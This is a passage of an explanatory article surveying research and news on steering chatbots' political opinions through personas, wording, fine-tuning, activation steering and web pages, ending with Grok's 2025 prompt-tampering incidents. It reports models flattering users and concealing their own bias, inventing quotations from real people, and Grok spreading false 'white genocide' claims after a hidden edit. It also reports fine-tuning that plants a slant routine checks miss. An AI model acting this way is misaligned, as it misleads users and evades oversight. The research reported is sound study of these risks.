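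None of these three studies put people under the same pressure, but Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, compare their results with earlier human experiments. They showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to it in 13.3% of trials, or 6.7% when told to reason first. In the human experiments, people went along with an obviously wrong majority about 32% of the time. One dissenter who gave the right answer cut the human figure to 5.5%, but a dissenter from the majority's own group made almost no difference to the models.

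The models seem less conformist by this measure, but they answered written questions on science and logic, while people in the classic experiments judged the length of lines with other people present. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) reports that leading commercial models also conform to an invented consensus under some conditions.

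An operator who wants a dependable messenger needs a model that follows the system prompt without giving in to the user. The GPT-6 and Claude models in Wang's experiment came close to this. They almost never changed their position for the client but sometimes did for the boss.

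## Tests of how far instructions and training move a model's politics

The evidence in Wang's audit files limited how far a model could reasonably move its estimate. Political opinions are less constrained by evidence, so instructions may move them much further. Researchers often measure this with the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that turns agreement or disagreement with 62 statements into two scores, one from left to right on economics and one from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions.

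### Personas in the system prompt

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (May 2026), Bućan, Sočec and colleagues gave 12 political personas to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Each persona was a system prompt of 70 to 250 words that told the model to adopt a set of beliefs, such as those of a revolutionary socialist or a hardline authoritarian. The model then responded to 70 statements in the style of the Political Compass by choosing one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each model responded to every statement ten times with each persona and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 answers.

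On a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty), the average model scored about 56 without a persona and about 6 with a hardline authoritarian persona. A long, non-political persona moved DeepSeek by only 4 points, compared with 38 for the extreme political ones, so prompt length doesn't explain the effect.

The choice of persona explained 88% of the variance in economic answers and 93% of the variance in answers about society. The choice of model explained less than 3%. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the first two figures are high partly because they designed the personas to cover the whole political range. A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose that two models rest one point apart, and that each receives one prompt that pushes it p points to the left and another that pushes it p points to the right. Each model rests half a point from their midpoint, so:

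Share of variance explained by the prompts = p² ÷ (p² + 0.5²)

Prompts that push 6 points each way explain 36 ÷ 36.25 = 99% of the variance, while prompts that push half a point each way explain 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 50%. The models differ by the same amount in both cases, and the percentage is higher in the first only because the researchers wrote stronger prompts. An earlier study that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire found the reverse, with the choice of model explaining more than 90% of the variance.

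The distance each model moved is more informative. Averaged over the 12 personas, it ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek to 33 for Kimi K2, though most models with adjacent averages were too close to rank.

How far a persona moves a model also depends on where the model starts. The extreme right-wing economic persona moved models by 52 points on average and the extreme left-wing one by 38. This doesn't necessarily mean that models are easier to push to the right, because six of the seven started on the economic left and so had further to go in that direction. They ended up about 11 points from the right-wing extreme and 8 from the left-wing one.

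Stronger wording didn't always shift the models' answers further. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under a revolutionary persona than under a milder left-wing one.

### Combinations that models resist

Bućan and colleagues asked seven models to take an economic and a social position at once. All seven matched the requested positions more closely when the pairing was familiar (left with progressive, or right with traditional) than when it was unusual. Personas that specified views only on economics and government also shifted answers about society, so operators can get opinions they didn't request.

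Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found a similar gap in eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They told the models to answer the Political Compass test as authoritarian leftists. Across all but the smallest model, an average of 74% of economic answers were left-wing, but only 48% of social answers were authoritarian. Random answers would average 50% on both. The cause could be safety training, a shortage of such views in the training text, or something else.

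The smallest model, with a billion parameters, answered as if at random under every persona. This placed it near the center of the political compass, so its score could be mistaken for a moderate one. Larger models' answers differed much more between personas. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested seven open models with 200,000 invented personas, also found broader shifts in larger models. Playing a political role consistently takes some ability, so operators may have more control over the opinions of better models.

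Asking a model to answer as a centrist mostly changed how strongly it answered. With a centrist persona, the largest Gemma model chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 21% of economic statements, down from 61% without a persona. But 64% of its answers still leaned left, compared with 71% without a persona. An operator who asks for a centrist may therefore get a milder version of the model's usual lean.

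### Short instructions and examples

*Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) found that system prompts had much less effect. It tested models on 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Telling a model to answer from a left-wing or right-wing position changed few answers from most models, and adding positions on nine topics, such as gun control and immigration, made little further difference. Examples had more effect than these instructions. When the user's message contained four political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers, most models' answers to the economic questions shifted considerably, and more examples produced larger shifts.

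The researchers then reversed the questions, so that "yes" became the less liberal answer. A model following a political view should have reversed its answers too. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the small Gemma 2 2B did, but most of the others shifted in the wrong direction. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models that shifted the wrong way had seen similar questionnaires in training. The examples may also have changed how readily a model said "yes" to anything, although they included both "yes" and "no" answers. Either way, the earlier shifts in these models are poor evidence that they had adopted a political position.

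The difference from Bućan and colleagues' results probably comes more from the models than from prompt length. Most of the models that resisted were small or old, whereas GPT-5 mini and nano moved noticeably even when the instruction was a single sentence.

One-sentence instructions also had large effects in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026). Eleven models each wrote paragraphs about situations in which a government restricts a right, such as freedom of movement after a natural disaster. GPT-4.1 rated the paragraphs from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). The system prompt told the model to be a "staunch defender" of either individual rights or government authority. In English, switching between the two moved the average rating by 3.10 points, out of a possible 4.

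Models differed widely in how far they moved. Without an instruction, Gemma 3 27B was among the models least willing to accept restrictions, averaging 2.27, but it came close to 5 when instructed to answer as a defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 2.4 under the same instruction. A model's usual position therefore poorly predicts how far an instruction will move it.

Models were on average easier to steer in English than in Romanian or Chinese, but Claude was harder to steer in English than in the other two languages. Samway and colleagues suggest that Claude's safety training may carry over imperfectly to other languages.

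### Wording and language

Users can change a model's answer without giving it a role, and often without meaning to. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, such as who owns Crimea and whether the 2017 blockade of Qatar was justified. They asked each question directly, then changed it in four ways. They used three phrasings each time and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Each case in the table is one model on one issue.

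| Change to the question | Cases in which the stance changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A brief argument against the model's first answer | 45 of 216 | 21% |
| Brief arguments for both sides | 37 of 216 | 17% |
| The question turned around | 27 of 216 | 13% |
| A local language instead of English | 30 of 126 | 24% |

In 118 of the 216 cases (55%), none of the changes altered the stance. That share would probably be lower if every case had included every test, but two small models couldn't answer the translated questions, and some issues had no local language. The language figure is somewhat inflated compared with the others, because a dispute between two countries counted as a change if the answer differed in either country's language.

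For seven disputes between countries with different languages, Alali and colleagues compared models' answers in the two countries' languages. Models took opposite sides in the two languages in 18 of 49 cases (36.7%). GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish. The researchers think this happens because texts in each language mostly favor that country's side. They used machine translation for the questions and answers, so a few reversals could be translation errors.

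Language matters less for general political values. Across the 14 languages that Debevc and colleagues tested, changing the language typically shifted a persona's coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10, too little to confuse one persona with another. The human-rights experiment is an exception, at least for one old model, GPT-3.5, whose average acceptance of restrictions was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

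Some models were much harder to move than others. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on 5 of the 24 issues and Mistral 7B on 19. DeepSeek, whose developer is Chinese, supported China's positions on Tibet and the South China Sea whatever the researchers did. GPT-5 first answered that demands for democracy drove the Arab Spring, but after reading a brief counterargument, it said they were not the main motive.

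### Questionnaires and conversations

A questionnaire can exaggerate steerability by forcing a model to choose a single label. The models that Bućan and colleagues tested chose "neutral" 38% of the time without a persona, but only 2% of the time with the persona of a revolutionary socialist. In an open conversation, the same model might have explained both sides before leaning toward one, but a label records only which side it leaned toward.

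A test's format can make a model appear to have a political position. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picked the first option would score 4.36 out of 10 toward the authoritarian end of the Political Compass. They avoided this error by varying the order of the options. They also found that a model's coordinates changed if it wrote out an answer before choosing an option.

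*Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared multiple-choice answers with open text from seven models. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of matched cases. Using the multiple-choice answers to predict the political direction of a model's writing would therefore have given the wrong result about three times in ten.

The human-rights experiment also compared models with four people on 20 of the situations. None of the eleven models differed significantly from the people when answering on a rating scale, but nine did when answering in paragraphs, and most of those nine were more willing than the people to accept restrictions. With only four people, this is weak evidence about human opinion, but it suggests that a model can give typical ratings on a questionnaire and still write unusual answers.

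A conversation also allows a chatbot to decline to answer, or to adapt to the person asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) examined 7,500 conversations with six deployed systems. All six adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but five held the same position for every user on climate change and Nazism. One overall score for steerability would hide this difference between topics. Political questions also tend to come up while a model is doing something else, such as writing a news article, a point that *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) makes about model preferences in general.

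Some models still obey when they are free to hedge, as Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly did when told to promote conspiracy theories.

### Fine-tuning on political text

Fine-tuning can give a model a political slant that appears without any instruction. In 2024 David Rozado found that models that had only general training were relatively unbiased, while fine-tuned ones leaned left, according to *MillStone* (2025). He and others also fine-tuned models toward chosen political positions.

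Later work shows that the training text need not look partisan. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions that favored free markets, and another on left-leaning answers to the same questions. The answers were in dry academic prose, named no parties or politicians, and all passed OpenAI's screening of training data. Yet the two models moved in opposite directions on unrelated subjects, including criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Their scores on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a routine check of their abilities would not have revealed the change.

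The researchers compared fine-tuning with putting five of the training examples in the original model's system prompt. The prompt moved the model in the same direction as fine-tuning, but less far. Fine-tuning used 200 examples, so this doesn't prove that it is stronger for the same amount of text.

Fine-tuning was also imprecise. Graham and colleagues used leading questions to invite extreme views, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 1:

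| Model | Questions inviting hard-right views | Questions inviting hard-left views |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The model trained on right-leaning economics became more extreme on both sets of questions. Some of the effect must therefore come from the model becoming less restrained in general, rather than moving to the right. A bank that wanted a free-market financial adviser could end up with a chatbot that endorses extreme views on other subjects.

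### Changing activations

People who run a model on their own computers can also redirect it while it is writing. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each, and fitted a statistical model to predict each author's party from the activations. With the activations from layer 18, the statistical model gave a random Republican's tweet a more Republican score than a random Democrat's about 94% of the time.

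The fitted weights define a direction, d, along which Republican and Democratic text differ. Software can push the activations, h, along this direction or remove the part of them that lies along it:

Pushed activations = h + a × d

Activations without the partisan part = h − (h · d) × d

Here d has a length of 1, a sets the strength of the push and which party it favors, and h · d measures how far the activations already point in the direction of d. Suppose there are only two activations, h = (3, 4), and d = (1, 0). The length of h is 5, so a push of 20% of that length has a strength of 1 and changes h to (4, 4). Removing the partisan part of h instead gives (0, 4). Tam's pushes were between 15% and 30% of the length of h.

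When the model completed a sentence about government health insurance for everyone, it praised a fairer system if pushed to the left and warned taxpayers if pushed to the right. The warning attributed a quotation to a real Republican congressman, but Tam could not find a source for it. Pushing the model to the left also led it to invent quotations from real people.

The control was far from exact. Pushing the model toward either side produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. Removing the partisan direction made some answers neutral but left others with a clear slant, so it is not a reliable way to make a model neutral. Tam suggests that partisanship may lie along more than one direction, or that later layers may restore it.

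*The Neutral Mask* (2026) found that post-training can block this kind of steering. A model with only general training wrote partisan text when pushed along directions linked to particular political content, such as progressive advocacy, but the post-trained version kept writing balanced text. Tam's model had also been post-trained, so the two results are in tension. This may be because Tam used a general party direction instead of directions for specific content.

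### Influence through web pages

People can influence what a chatbot says by changing what it finds when it searches the web. *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a New York Times story in The Straits Times, describes how Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's legislature, did this. A chatbot had recommended his opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, the chatbot recommended him.

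This is one candidate's experience, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question even if no page has changed. A better test would repeat the question many times before and after the change, and do the same for candidates who changed nothing. Caucus AI, a company that studies what chatbots tell voters, found that new text on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to reach a chatbot's answer.

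Lloyd used advice from CampSight, a tool from the progressive group Run for Something. Jordan Haines, who leads the team that built the tool and has an interest in promoting it, told Marketplace in *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies AI and democracy at Northeastern University, told the Times that the process is very difficult to control because models are unpredictable.

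Consultants pitched a much more extensive plan to the campaign of Mike Minogue, a Republican running for governor of Massachusetts, according to *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They proposed publishing hundreds of policy pages, paying for placements on sites that chatbots often cite and posting on Reddit. They would then track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. The campaign did not respond to Reuters, and there is no evidence that the plan worked.

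Models can give slanted answers even when they are given articles from all sides. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, gave models 1,907 questions, each with three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning source. Each article contained enough information to answer the question. The researchers split each article's answer into separate facts and marked those whose inclusion could sway a reader. The models repeated such facts from some sides more than others. Newer and larger models were no less biased, but the side they favored most changed between generations. Attempts to reduce the bias mostly made answers shorter, which also removed useful facts. Deciding which facts are slanted is partly a matter of judgment, and the human annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46).

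### Access, visibility and duration

These experiments use different scales, so their effects can't be ranked together. The methods also differ in who can use them and how easily others can notice them.

| Method | Who can use it | What the user can see | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt or persona | The operator; users, through custom instructions | Usually only the answers, if the operator wrote it | Until someone edits it |
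| Wording, language and examples | The user | Everything | One conversation |
| Fine-tuning | The developer; an operator with an open model or a fine-tuning service | Only the answers | As long as that version of the model is in use |
| Changing activations | Anyone who runs the model themselves | Only the answers | As long as the software applies the change |
| Web pages | Anyone whose pages the chatbot's search finds | The sources, if the chatbot cites them | Until the pages or the search results change |

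A system prompt is the most flexible of these methods because an operator can give each user a different one, but it leaves a written record. A fine-tuned model contains no such text, and its slant remains even if a new operator writes a neutral system prompt. Outsiders would have to compare its answers with those of the original model to detect the change. Publishing pages requires no access to the model, but a rival candidate can publish pages too.

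Bućan and colleagues point out that a product can build a profile from a user's past conversations and adjust it automatically. Such a profile could steer the model's politics as a persona does, even though nobody chose the slant or wrote the profile, and the user may be unable to inspect it.

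## Tests of whose opinion shapes a chatbot's advice

Users can steer a chatbot without giving it a persona, just by mentioning which way they lean when they ask for advice. The chatbot might follow that lean, push toward an answer it favors because of its training, or avoid taking a side. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Amazon researchers Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured how often six models did each, using 220 questions on which reasonable people disagree. The questions covered public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette and software engineering (50 each), and how far to trust AI (20).

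### Four ways of asking a question

Each question came with two opposing answers. The researchers put it to each model in four ways, starting a new conversation each time.

| Framing | What the user asks for |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | The answer the model would pick if it had to |
| Advocacy | The strongest argument for one of the answers |
| Hypothetical | Help thinking through a question someone has asked the user, who leans toward one answer |
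| Advice | Help with the user's own decision, with the same lean |

The model's usual pick in the forced choice counts as its own side. In the other three framings, the user names one answer in half of the conversations and the opposite answer in the rest. Two other models rate how strongly each reply supports either answer, from −4 to +4. Pradhan and colleagues set the signs so that a positive score favors the model's own side, and then calculate two measures:

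Own influence, m = (score when the user names the model's side + score when the user names the other side) ÷ 2

Ask influence, d = (score when the user names the model's side − score when the user names the other side) ÷ 2

Suppose that a model picks the tram line when forced to choose. Its reply to a resident who leans toward the tram scores +3, and its reply to one who leans against it scores −1:

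m = (3 + (−1)) ÷ 2 = 1

d = (3 − (−1)) ÷ 2 = 2

The replies shift 2 points toward whichever side the resident favors (d = 2), around a midpoint 1 point in favor of the tram (m = 1). Pradhan and colleagues call one extreme compliance (m = 0, d = 4), in which the reply fully backs whatever the user favors. The opposite extreme is conviction (m = 4, d = 0), in which the reply fully backs the model's own side whatever the user favors. A model that never takes a side scores zero on both measures.

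### Following, overriding and withholding a verdict

All six models complied almost fully when asked to argue for an answer. Across all the topics, d averaged 3.87 and m was close to zero, so the models argued against their own side about as strongly as for it. The hypothetical framing produced much larger differences between models, as these results for the policy questions show:

| Model | Own influence (m) | Ask influence (d) | Replies with no verdict |
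|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly agreed with the user, while Claude and Muse usually gave no verdict. Grok argued for its own position much more strongly than the others did. When users asked whether governments should cancel student debt, all six of Grok's replies began with "No", whichever side the user favored.

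Grok's average score was 2.93 (1.52 + 1.41) when the user leaned toward its side and 0.11 (1.52 − 1.41) when the user leaned the other way. Grok almost always reached a verdict, so an average near zero means that it contradicted users who disagreed with it on some questions and followed them on others. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, which is too strong for its average reply.

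Claude and Muse behaved alike, but only Muse was leaving a clear preference out of its answers. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions, compared with 4% for Claude. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* had earlier tested seven chatbots and found that most had safeguards against taking political sides but that users could easily get around them. The exceptions were Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.

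When the decision was the user's own, the models followed the user's leaning less (d fell by about 0.5 on average) and favored their own side about as much as before. Every model favored its own side more than four times as strongly on moral dilemmas as on public policy.

### Undisclosed disagreement

In the hypothetical framing, replies criticized only the user's position 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's side, and 16% when the user leaned toward it. The model said it had a view of its own in only 15% of all these critical replies. The share was 42% for Claude, 9% for GPT, 1% for Grok and zero for Muse.

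For example, two users asked Claude whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much they pay in rent. One leaned toward yes and the other toward no. Claude offered to test each user's view, and both replies favored yes, which was Claude's own position. Either user could easily have mistaken the reply for a neutral test.

The 85% also includes replies that openly take a side. Grok's reply that governments should not cancel student debt, for example, counts as undisclosed because Grok doesn't present that verdict as its own opinion.

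Also, most sensible advisers would give the same answer to some of the questions. For example, one user was deciding whether to stand in the aisle while the plane was still taxiing. A reply that discourages this whatever the user prefers may simply be good advice.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing a detail that should not affect the answer. In one test, a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned a possible investment in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose that the company had influenced its answer. GPT models showed no bias toward OpenAI. These results do not rank the models fairly, because the researchers developed most of their tests by trying them on Claude. They also describe many of the biases they found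 as small.

### Reading a model's side from its activations

Ministral's replies on policy followed the user closely and showed little sign of its own side. Pradhan and colleagues used a linear probe to check whether its activations did. A linear probe is a simple statistical model that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, and the researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples. A score above zero predicts that the user leans toward the model's side, and a score below zero predicts the opposite. The researchers tested the probe on questions they had not used to fit it. Each question appeared with both leans, so the probe could not predict the lean from the topic alone.

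The probe was right for 88% of Ministral's policy prompts, compared with a baseline of 53%. With about 100 prompts, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Ministral's activations therefore contained information about whether the user agreed with its side, although its replies barely reflected that information.

This does not show that Ministral has an opinion in the way a person does. A probe can use anything that distinguishes the two groups of prompts, such as which answer sounds more reasonable or appears more often in the training text. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may partly detect the model's general persona as an assistant. A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information when it writes a reply.

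### Testing whether the activations affect the advice

To find out, the researchers changed the activations of the three open models, Ministral, Qwen and Muse, much as Tam did with Llama. They took the average activations when the user agreed with the model's side and subtracted the average when the user disagreed. The difference gave them a direction for pushing the model away from its own side. The full push was three times the size of that difference.

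Qwen's average score in the hypothetical framing went from +1.29 to −1.76, so its replies now favored the side it had rejected. Ministral's score also reversed, but Muse's did not. A half-strength push had a smaller effect, and a full-strength push in a random direction changed little, so the reversal was not just an effect of disturbing the model. When the models wrote arguments on request, the full push hardly affected which side they argued for.

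This is good evidence that activations along this direction can change a model's advice, but weaker evidence that they normally do, because removing the direction left the replies unchanged. Pradhan and colleagues suggest this is because the models store the same information in more than one place. The full push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, which the researchers excluded. The weaker push left 96% of replies usable and shifted the advice the same way. Outside researchers cannot run this test on GPT, Claude or Grok because those models' activations are not public.

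### What a forced choice reveals

All of these results depend on treating a forced choice as the model's position. Pradhan and colleagues say in an appendix that they mean only how the model behaves in that test, not a belief, but elsewhere they write about the side a model "privately" holds. A model may pick a side only because the question demands one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly declined to give political opinions when asked directly but gave a direct answer to about 80% of multiple-choice questions, according to *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*

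A chatbot's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. Without information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85% and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

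Törnberg and Schimmel think the models assumed a left-leaning audience when users didn't state their politics. When asked which answer the user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. In a separate test, they usually guessed that the user was a researcher, pollster or academic. The models also had less room to move left than right, which explains part of the difference in how far they moved each way. Agência FAPESP reports that researchers in Brazil also found that all 21 models they tested shifted their answers toward the user's stated politics.

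A chatbot's apparent position can also change when a user argues with it. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. The median rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear, was 50% when the user asked direct questions and 79% when the user argued. Most models that seemed to have a position under direct questioning ended up mirroring the user.

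On moral dilemmas, however, a model's forced choice predicted how it replied to users who had announced opposite views, since replies to both kinds of user tilted toward the model's pick. This would not happen if the forced choice were only a guess about the audience. On policy, m was no higher than 0.31 for any model except Grok. The evidence that models have positions of their own is therefore stronger on moral questions than on political ones.

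### ChatGPT's memory during the 2026 midterms

Most users don't state their politics in every question, but a chatbot may have information about them from earlier conversations. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton University researchers tested whether this information affects ChatGPT's answers in people's own accounts. In the last four days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT a set of political questions, each twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

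Two AI judges scored the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale, where −3 leans furthest toward the Democrats and +3 furthest toward the Republicans. They did not know which answers used memory. ChatGPT gives slightly different answers each time, so the researchers subtracted this ordinary variation:

Memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers with the same setting

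If a user's answers score −1 and −1 with memory and 0 and 0 without it, the effect is 1 − 0 = 1. If they score −1 and 0 with memory and 0 and 0 without it, both average gaps are 0.5, so the effect is zero.

The average effect was 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. Memory moved answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 SD on average. The difference came mostly from what the answers emphasized, and the researchers found no substantial change in tone or in the sources cited. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. One went to a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. The same user got a neutral answer with memory off.

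These preliminary figures measure changes in ChatGPT's answers, not in anyone's opinion or vote. A shift of a tenth of a point is hard to notice in a single answer. Turning memory off may not remove all personalization, since the model can often still access a user's name and approximate location. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which political distortion in AI advice matters most when a person's preferences and prior beliefs diverge, as they might for a Democrat who expects a Democratic policy to fail.

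### Tests with simulated users

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects. Another model, DeepSeek, played users with five political outlooks, from far left to far right. The simulated users argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines but never stated their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, according to the abstract.

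How much the chatbots adapted depended on the question. After the conversations, the researchers asked them whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT flatly said no in more than 85% of cases when the simulated user was a centrist or a liberal, but in only about 60% to 70% when the user was on the far right. It said no almost every time when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, whatever the user's politics.

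Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates a ceiling because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people would. One of their measures of agreement also relied on the simulated user to decide when it had won the argument. To check the result on real people, they examined 7,674 political conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's wording from −1 (liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant"). When the user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average. But copying someone's vocabulary is a much weaker form of agreement than adopting their position.

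In March 2026 the Financial Times published a test that seemed to show that chatbots pull people away from political extremes. The journalist John Burn-Murdoch had several chatbots discuss 61 topics with simulated users, half of whom had political views based on those of real Americans. According to the news site Hvylya, Grok nudged users toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them toward the center-left. All four moderated the views of hardliners on both sides.

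But Burn-Murdoch did not measure anyone's opinion after a conversation. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), says that the test used a weighted average:

Final position = 0.8 × user's starting position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

The test assumed that people would move a fifth of the way toward a chatbot's position. On a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), a chatbot at 45 would move one user from 5 to 13 and another from 95 to 85. This formula moderates every user whose views are more extreme than the chatbot's, so the test is evidence only that the chatbots gave fairly moderate answers. Rosen-Birch objects that the *Science* experiments cited for the 20% figure used chatbots instructed to persuade, and did not find a general shift of that size.

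Even whether a chatbot appears to lean left or right may depend on the test. The Washington Post also found Grok more right-leaning than other chatbots, but Grok still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*.

### Why arguing a side differs from giving advice

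A user can ask a chatbot to argue for a given conclusion or to help think a question through. These are different tasks, just as a lawyer who will argue any client's case in court may still tell a client in private that the case is weak. When the user leaves the conclusion open, the model's training determines how much the user's own leaning affects the answer.

Different parts of training can have conflicting effects on a model's advice. Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training a model on their ratings may teach it to agree with the user, as Törnberg and Schimmel point out. Training for political even-handedness may teach it to withhold a verdict, and training for blunt answers may teach it to contradict the user. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training because all six could argue either side. They did not compare differently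 trained versions of the same model, so they can't say which part of the training was responsible.

They also had no human advisers for comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This held even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. At least in personal matters, people asking for advice seem to sway chatbots more easily than they sway human advisers.

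An operator may find it harder to control a chatbot's advice than to get it to argue openly. Pradhan and colleagues did not test this, because they gave every model the same neutral system prompt. But in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot with a hidden instruction to oppose universal basic income often began with the policy's benefits. The tram campaign's chatbot would probably argue for the line when asked to. If a resident instead asked whether the line was a good idea, the chatbot might favor whichever side the resident leaned toward or give both sides, unless the campaign's instructions covered such questions and the model followed them.

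## Recorded cases of redirected chatbots and the rules developers set

Grok is the best publicly documented case of a company changing the politics of a chatbot that people were already using. Elon Musk's company xAI both develops and operates it. Grok posts replies on Musk's social network, X, when users tag it, so strangers can compare its answers and notice changes.

### Unauthorized changes to Grok's instructions

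In February 2025, users discovered an instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee for making the change without approval, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). xAI removed the instruction, but *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Grok's answers about the two men were still milder in April, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or some other hidden control. A routine model update could have had the same effect, and outsiders couldn't tell which it was.

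At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI edited Grok's prompt again. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions by bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). Two computer scientists told 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a chatbot very quickly, and didn't care about side effects, would edit its prompt (*Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, 2025).

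The replies stopped within hours, but xAI took nearly two days to explain them. It said an employee had broken company policy by directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, require a review of every change and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

With the May instruction, one employee redirected Grok's public replies all at once, but the exact wording is uncertain. Grok told Fortune (2025) that xAI had directed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real. But Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that chatbots can invent accounts of their own instructions.

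### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Users soon noticed a shift to the right. One reply called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to Fortune (2025).

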